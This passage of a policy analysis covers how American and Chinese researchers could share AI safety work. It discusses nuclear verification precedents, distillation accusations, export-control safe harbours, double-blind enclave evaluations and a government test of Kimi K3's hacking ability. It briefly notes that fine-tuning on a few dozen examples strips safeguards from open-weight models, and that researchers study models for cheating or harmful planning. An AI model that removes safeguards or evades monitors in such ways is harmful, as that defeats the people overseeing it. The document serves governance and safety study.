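Checks on computing would also miss much AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. A treaty could therefore limit the largest training runs and still fail to stop the research that makes each run more productive. Scher's 28 possible remedies include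 interviews, search warrants and employee-monitoring software, all of which would intrude on scientists much more than counting chips would.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the locks for its nuclear weapons, while it was still working out how to secure its own arsenal. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with allied forces.

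The early locks would have rated very well on all four risks. They worked much like combination locks, were simple enough to explain without describing a warhead, and didn't make a bomb more powerful.

Later locks were harder to share because designers built them deep into the weapon, so explaining the lock meant explaining part of the bomb. When China asked for the technology in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American designs. China's case differed from the Soviet Union's largely in how deeply the locks were built into the weapon. Their purpose was the same as it had been thirty years earlier, and China's interest in preventing accidents was as genuine as the Soviet Union's had been.

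AI safety methods vary in the same way. A rule that a human must approve certain actions by an AI agent is like an early lock because it can be explained without describing the model, while a change to how a company trains its model is more like a late lock.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they could not agree on how to measure each other's explosions. The Americans wanted a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb, the shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing showed the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from a distance.

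American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments then decided to settle the matter by trying out the verification methods. The Americans set off a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, the Soviets set one off at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and both countries measured both explosions.

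The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that the Nevada test cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the measuring equipment. At Semipalatinsk, the Soviet hosts invited the Americans to drill the hole with their own rig, to their own standards. This dealt with the same fear of tampering that Bucknall and colleagues raise about joint verification tools.

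In an official statement after the second test, now held by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States declared that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective and unintrusive. The United States was not a neutral judge of its own method, but the Soviet Union did accept on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty was ratified in 1990. The cable measured only the size of the explosion and revealed little about the bomb.

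Some participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result. Politics also favoured the experiment, since relations had improved under Mikhail Gorbachev and both governments wanted a treaty they had already signed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rival scientists can solve a verification problem when their leaders want it solved, but weak evidence that scientific cooperation creates that political will.

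### Where the comparison with AI fails

No treaty between the United States and China limits the training of AI models, so a joint team working on verification would have no agreed rule to verify. When the scientists met in the 1980s, negotiators had long since set a limit of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests, so the scientists knew exactly what to measure. It could still be useful to have a method for AI ready before negotiations begin.

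Nuclear explosions also shake the ground, which outsiders can detect, whereas much AI research leaves no detectable physical trace. The two governments owned their bombs and test sites, so they could invite each other in. American AI companies own most of the models and data centres an inspector would want to see, and they would have to protect their secrets from competitors as well as from China.

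AI technology also changes much faster. The cable method suited any large underground explosion and would have worked equally well ten years later. A method for detecting deception might stop working when developers change how they build their models, so rivals would have to keep exchanging findings, and each exchange would carry the same four risks.

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China is in some ways a closer precedent. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), it followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led in every part of the field and China was a latecomer "eager to learn". The American lead in AI is much narrower, which gives both sides more reason to hold back.

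A shared interest in safety does not guarantee that cooperation will last. In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre near Beijing to improve the security of nuclear materials. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), although experts from both countries held an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

### The case for secrecy

People who want to restrict sharing can point out that it is often impossible to tell beforehand whether a safety finding will also improve capabilities. The researchers who first asked models to reason step by step could not have known how much the industry would come to rely on the technique. A method that makes AI more dependable may also persuade a rival's army to deploy a weapon it had considered too erratic. That would put the people it targets in more danger, even though the weapon would malfunction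 less.

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate technique in itself, but says the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and used intermediaries to hide their activity while collecting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

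The accusation matters for safety research because the companies allegedly sought the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. Safety researchers read the same reasoning for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Transcripts that help a Chinese colleague study a model's faults could therefore also help a Chinese company train a better model.

The quantities are usually very different. A test with 3,000 questions and 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each would produce 3 million tokens, or 0.3% of one billion. But a small, well-chosen collection can be valuable. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved an existing model's performance in competition mathematics with 1,000 examples of another model's reasoning. Sharing a few dozen transcripts that illustrate a fault is therefore much safer than sharing every transcript from a large test.

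The advisory gives less support for restricting papers and meetings. The companies it names allegedly got their data through ordinary accounts, cloud services and resellers, not from safety researchers. Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped them. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

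Cryptography offers the clearest recent example of a finding that may be too dangerous to publish. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind a new generation of encryption, which one of its models had found. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat in it but warns against dismissing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the US government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

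In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Restricting access makes sense because banks and governments can't replace their encryption overnight, so publishing a practical attack on it would help criminals and spies before anyone could respond. Even a hint can help a rival, because a team that knows an attack exists is more likely to keep looking for it.

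Most safety findings, such as a method for detecting deception, are mainly useful for preventing harm. A method for breaking encryption is dangerous in itself, as are the answers to a biological-weapons test. The cryptography dispute justifies restricting a small class of findings, but it is a poor model for the whole field.

### The case for telling a rival

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, mainly because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness, secrecy mostly delays the defenders. Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT, co-founded an encryption company and so has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

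An earlier discovery supports her view. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working largely by itself for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Birch (2026) explains in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that experts had examined HAWK for two years without noticing the weakness. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the system from the American standards process.

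Publication worked well for HAWK because it was still only a candidate and was easy to withdraw. A weakness in a system that millions of people already use is a harder case, and Goldwasser's call for careful disclosure leaves room for delay while users switch. The disagreement is then mostly about how long to wait and who should know in the meantime.

Her argument applies more strongly to faults in AI models. Companies in both countries build language models in similar ways, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. If American researchers find such a trick and keep it from Chinese developers, criminals may still discover it and use it on Chinese models. Many of those models are open-weight and run on computers around the world, including in the United States. Americans who help a Chinese company fix a fault before it releases a model therefore also protect other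 Americans.

Scher and colleagues take the argument furthest. They think a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction no matter who built it, so caution in one country would not be enough. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They argue that the United States and China should both accept inspections and some loss of secrets, because the alternative is much worse.

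How persuasive this is depends on how likely a serious accident seems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety finding would lower the yearly chance of a serious accident with the rival's AI from 4% to 3%, and that half of such accidents would also do damage at home. Sharing the finding would then lower the yearly chance of damage at home by half a percentage point:

(4% − 3%) × 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points

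A government would have to weigh that against the advantage it gave up. For a deception detector developed on an open-weight model, the advantage is so small that even a slight gain in safety would justify sharing. An unpublished training technique might provide a lead of several months, and officials who expected only minor accidents would keep it. Officials who shared the fears of Scher and colleagues might still refuse to share it, since the technique would also bring superintelligence closer.

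## Ways to keep exchange open under the rules

Even a safety finding that is harmless to share may never reach a rival's researchers, because a licence would take too long or a lawyer advises against the meeting. Governments, companies and institutes have tried several remedies, though mostly in other fields or between allies.

### General licences and safe harbours

A safe harbour is a written assurance that people who meet stated conditions are not breaking a rule. A general licence has a similar effect, because it permits a class of dealings without individual applications. In 2004, the US Treasury issued general licences for publishing with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan. Nothing similar appears to exist for AI safety research, but BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has created a provision for technical standards that is a close model.

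When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers were drafting 5G standards in the same committees as Huawei's staff. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* explains that companies feared breaking the law by accident if listed firms were present. BIS issued a temporary general licence within a week, but dropped the part on standards that August because it thought existing rules were enough. In June 2020 it authorised some disclosures, but only to Huawei, so companies still held back in case other listed firms were present.

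BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the permission to other listed organisations. This still left gaps because BIS had been listing hundreds of organisations under legal provisions that the permission did not cover. BIS (2024) closed these gaps by taking qualifying material outside export controls altogether, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants*. This was BIS's fourth attempt in five years to write a permission that companies might trust.

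The 2022 conditions suggest what a safe harbour for safety research could require. The technology had to be low-level or concern encryption, the disclosure had to help develop or apply a standard, and the standard had to be intended for publication. BIS defined a standard as voluntary rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, which could include a protocol for reporting AI incidents. Americans who draft such a protocol with staff from a listed Chinese institute may therefore already have a safe harbour. It would not cover a joint test that used private code for any other purpose.

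BIS acted because it judged American absence from standards work more dangerous than the release of low-level technology. Safety researchers could make the same case for protocols, but it would be harder for tests of advanced models, which often involve more sensitive material. A BIS safe harbour also wouldn't bind the Treasury, the National Science Foundation or the Chinese government. Any exemption for "safety research" would give companies a reason to describe other work that way.

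### Advance opinions

A researcher can also ask BIS about a particular plan, but must do so in writing. The regulations, as published by CustomsMobile, give BIS 30 calendar days to answer, which is reasonable for a project planned months ahead but too slow for a late invitation to a workshop.

BIS may later rescind an opinion, as it did with the general opinion on standards work with listed organisations that it published in August 2019. Researchers also have few published opinions to reason from. In BIS's *Advisory opinions*, an archived list of selected opinions, the one before the 2019 opinion dates from November 2014. Old opinions on cloud computing provided some of the best arguments against the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, but did not prevent it.

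### Subjects instead of nationalities

Governments could restrict access to a short list of dangerous subjects, regardless of nationality, and leave everything else open. Under such a rule, a Chinese student could work on interpretability in California, while an American without clearance could not see the answers to a biological-weapons test. President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research similarly requires the government to classify dangerous research and leave the rest unrestricted.

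Canada's funding policy considers the technology as well as the partner, but it lists AI and machine learning in general, a category too broad to distinguish a weapons test from a study of chatbot honesty.

The Canadian AI safety institute recommends narrower limits on what evaluators publish. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Canadians favor openness about a test's purpose and method. They would withhold hacking datasets, material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Those items, plus unpublished model weights, would make a reasonable first draft of a list of restricted subjects. Officials would have to revise the list often, and it would not satisfy those who object to any work that trains scientists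 at military-linked universities.

### Open results and neutral ground

Publishing all joint results deals with more of the rules than any other single step. It excludes most research from American export controls and lets suspicious officials see what the partners did. It doesn't lift sanctions or funding bans, and China's export catalogue has no exemption for published technology.

Publishing a test can also ruin it, because its questions can end up in models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Keeping the questions private avoids this but brings them back under export control.

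Meeting in a third country mainly solves the problem of American visas. Export controls have also encouraged organisers to meet outside the United States. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that standards bodies had begun to see the country as "a less than ideal place" to meet. But each country's rules still apply to its own participants wherever they meet, so changing the venue affects who can attend more than what they can say.

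A neutral host can issue the invitations and supply the computers as well as provide a room. Singapore has the best record among possible hosts, and its AI safety institute recently helped try out a method of confidential testing. The United Nations is another candidate. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that a UN-promoted network of AI centres began work in Geneva in July, with a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai as a founding member. The network is meant to build skills in developing countries, so it has no record of testing advanced models. China's own World AI Cooperation Organisation would not look neutral to Americans, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as "viewed as a rival" to American-led efforts.

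### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes that test AI for governments have had an international network since November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

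China is not a member of the network and might not regard it as neutral anyway, since the American testing centre, CAISI (2026), says it will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

Chinese researchers can still use what the network publishes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guide to good practice, explains how outside testers should define what they are measuring, choose a test, draw out a model's full ability and look for errors. A laboratory in Shanghai could follow the same method with its own questions. But if two sets of questions differ in difficulty, a gap between the scores may not reflect any difference between the models.

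The guide covers only AI model tests that software can grade. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, all of which are among the tests rivals most need to agree on. The members plan to work on agent tests next.

### Supervised access

Under supervised access, a developer lets outsiders test a model without handing over the weights, which would be the clearest case of an export.

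British testers have had unusually deep access of this kind. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails and use of its internal safety monitors in 2025. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the British institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model when the company first held it back as too dangerous to release.

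The developer decides how much the testers see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers are not told how companies train their top models. Anthropic later launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. The June 2026 order showed that the American government may require a licence even for remote use.

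Ordinary supervised access protects the developer better than the tester, because the developer's computers receive every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds existing methods particularly weak at protecting evaluators' secrets. Between allies, the tester can rely on contracts and the developer's promise not to keep the questions. An American company and a Chinese state institute would have much less reason to trust each other, and no supervised test between such a pair is publicly known.

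### A test that reveals only the score

Suppose a state university in Shanghai that is not on any American list has 500 private questions in Chinese that test whether a model will help with fraud. An American company wants to try them on an unreleased model. The company won't share its weights, and the university won't share its questions because the company could train the model to pass the test.

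Trask and colleagues describe a way to run such a test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a record of the software it is running, and outsiders can check the signature. In the Shanghai case, the test would have seven steps:

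1. The two sides agree on the question, such as how many of the 500 requests the model helps with. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the university prepares its questions and a grading program.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. If the machine is in the United States, the weights never leave the country.
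3. Each side asks for the signed record and compares it with the software they agreed to use.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to find errors early.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
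7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have chosen. The result might be that the model helped with 45 of the 500 requests, or 9%.

The sixth step could cause legal trouble because the company would be showing unpublished source code to a Chinese university, which is an export even if the weights stay secret. Ordinary code would usually need no licence, since this university is unlisted. The university would have to check its grading program against China's restrictions on automatic marking.

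The two sides would also have to decide whether anyone could read the model's answers. Releasing only the score would prevent the university from using the answers to copy the model. But software would then have to do all the grading, and NAAIMES advises testers to check automated grading against human judgement on a sample. The testers could do this check beforehand on answers from an open-weight model.

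Google DeepMind has tried the method with confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outside partners had tested one of the company's smaller Gemini models this way. In one pilot, the research institute AVERI used unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute used private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial that involved Anthropic and the British institute but used only public material. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software for all three.

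The pilots fell short of the full design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and Google's own services checked the enclave's signed record. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but a Chinese university would have to trust Google, Intel and Nvidia not to work together against it. An American company would presumably be just as wary of an enclave on Chinese chips.

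*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers, so that neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device is only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research before governments could use them to check compliance with rules or treaties. Scher suggests a related method for treaties, in which an AI would read a company's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had tricked the AI.

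Even a perfect enclave would still require legal work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, not computing power, were the main bottleneck.

### What outsiders learned about Kimi K3

Publishing a model's weights avoids most of this negotiation. Foreign researchers can then download and test the model without a joint project, a visa or a signed agreement with the developer, though they must still follow the licence.

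The British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. In the first test, ExploitBench, the model had to write attack code for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

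| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than Kimi K3 |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

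Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison covers what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3's overall hacking score was also uncertain because it was based only on ExploitBench. The institutes say the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

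Publication of the weights removes that obstacle, and Moonshot did later release them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Cost is another matter. As Woodward and Rogoyski report, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

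2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

Many university groups cannot afford that, although storing the numbers less precisely would reduce the total.

Kimi K3's weights do not come with a record of the training data, the safety methods Moonshot tried and abandoned, or the results of its internal tests, and this information is hard to recover from the weights however much an outsider spends. Moonshot warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. Outsiders can look for that behaviour, but only Moonshot can explain what it saw during training and whether it tried to correct the behaviour.

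The channel also runs mostly in one direction, because the leading American models are closed and a Chinese institute cannot study them as thoroughly as Americans can study Kimi K3.

### Released weights and misuse

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards within minutes. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. When AISI tested this on biological models in October 2026, the method worked well at first, but further training by a user might undo it.

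The danger grows as open models improve. In July 2026 AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A criminal who cannot use today's best closed model may therefore wait only about half a year for an open one of similar ability.

Gomes replies that restricting open models would push users towards services that nobody monitors. Part of his evidence is that smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade hardware controls, but it is only indirect evidence of what they would do without new open models. He also points out that researchers removed safeguards from a closed model through the developer's own customisation service. However, a developer can monitor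 or close such a service, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy of a model.

The objection gives developers a good reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing it, and perhaps not to release it at all. Once the weights are public, though, criminals have them too, so the objection is a poor reason to stop foreign researchers from studying them.

### Ranking the means by their record

This ranking weights use between Americans and Chinese more heavily than use between allies, and repeated use more heavily than a single trial. The three highest-ranked methods are easier to use because they need little or no unpublished material. Joint tests of the most advanced models usually need a lot of it, and there are far fewer recorded examples of them.

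| Rank | Means | Record | Used between Americans and Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishing joint results | Decades of co-authored papers | Yes |
| 2 | Third countries and neutral hosts | Repeated dialogues and conferences | Yes |
| 3 | Testing published weights | Several assessments of Chinese models | Yes, mostly by Western testers |
| 4 | General licences and safe harbours | Publishing since 2004, standards since 2019 | Yes, for standards |
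| 5 | Supervised access | Regular government tests of American models | None publicly known |
| 6 | Shared methods with dangerous content withheld | The network's 2026 guide | No joint use known, but Chinese testers can read it |
| 7 | Advance opinions | Long available, but BIS rescinded a highly relevant one | Yes, for standards |
| 8 | Tests that reveal only the score | Two pilots with real secrets | No |
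| Only proposed | A safe harbour specifically for AI safety research | None | No |
| Only proposed | Subject lists that fully replace nationality tests for AI research | None, though Canada's policy is a partial step | No |
| Only proposed | Verification hardware that rival governments could both trust | Designs only | No |
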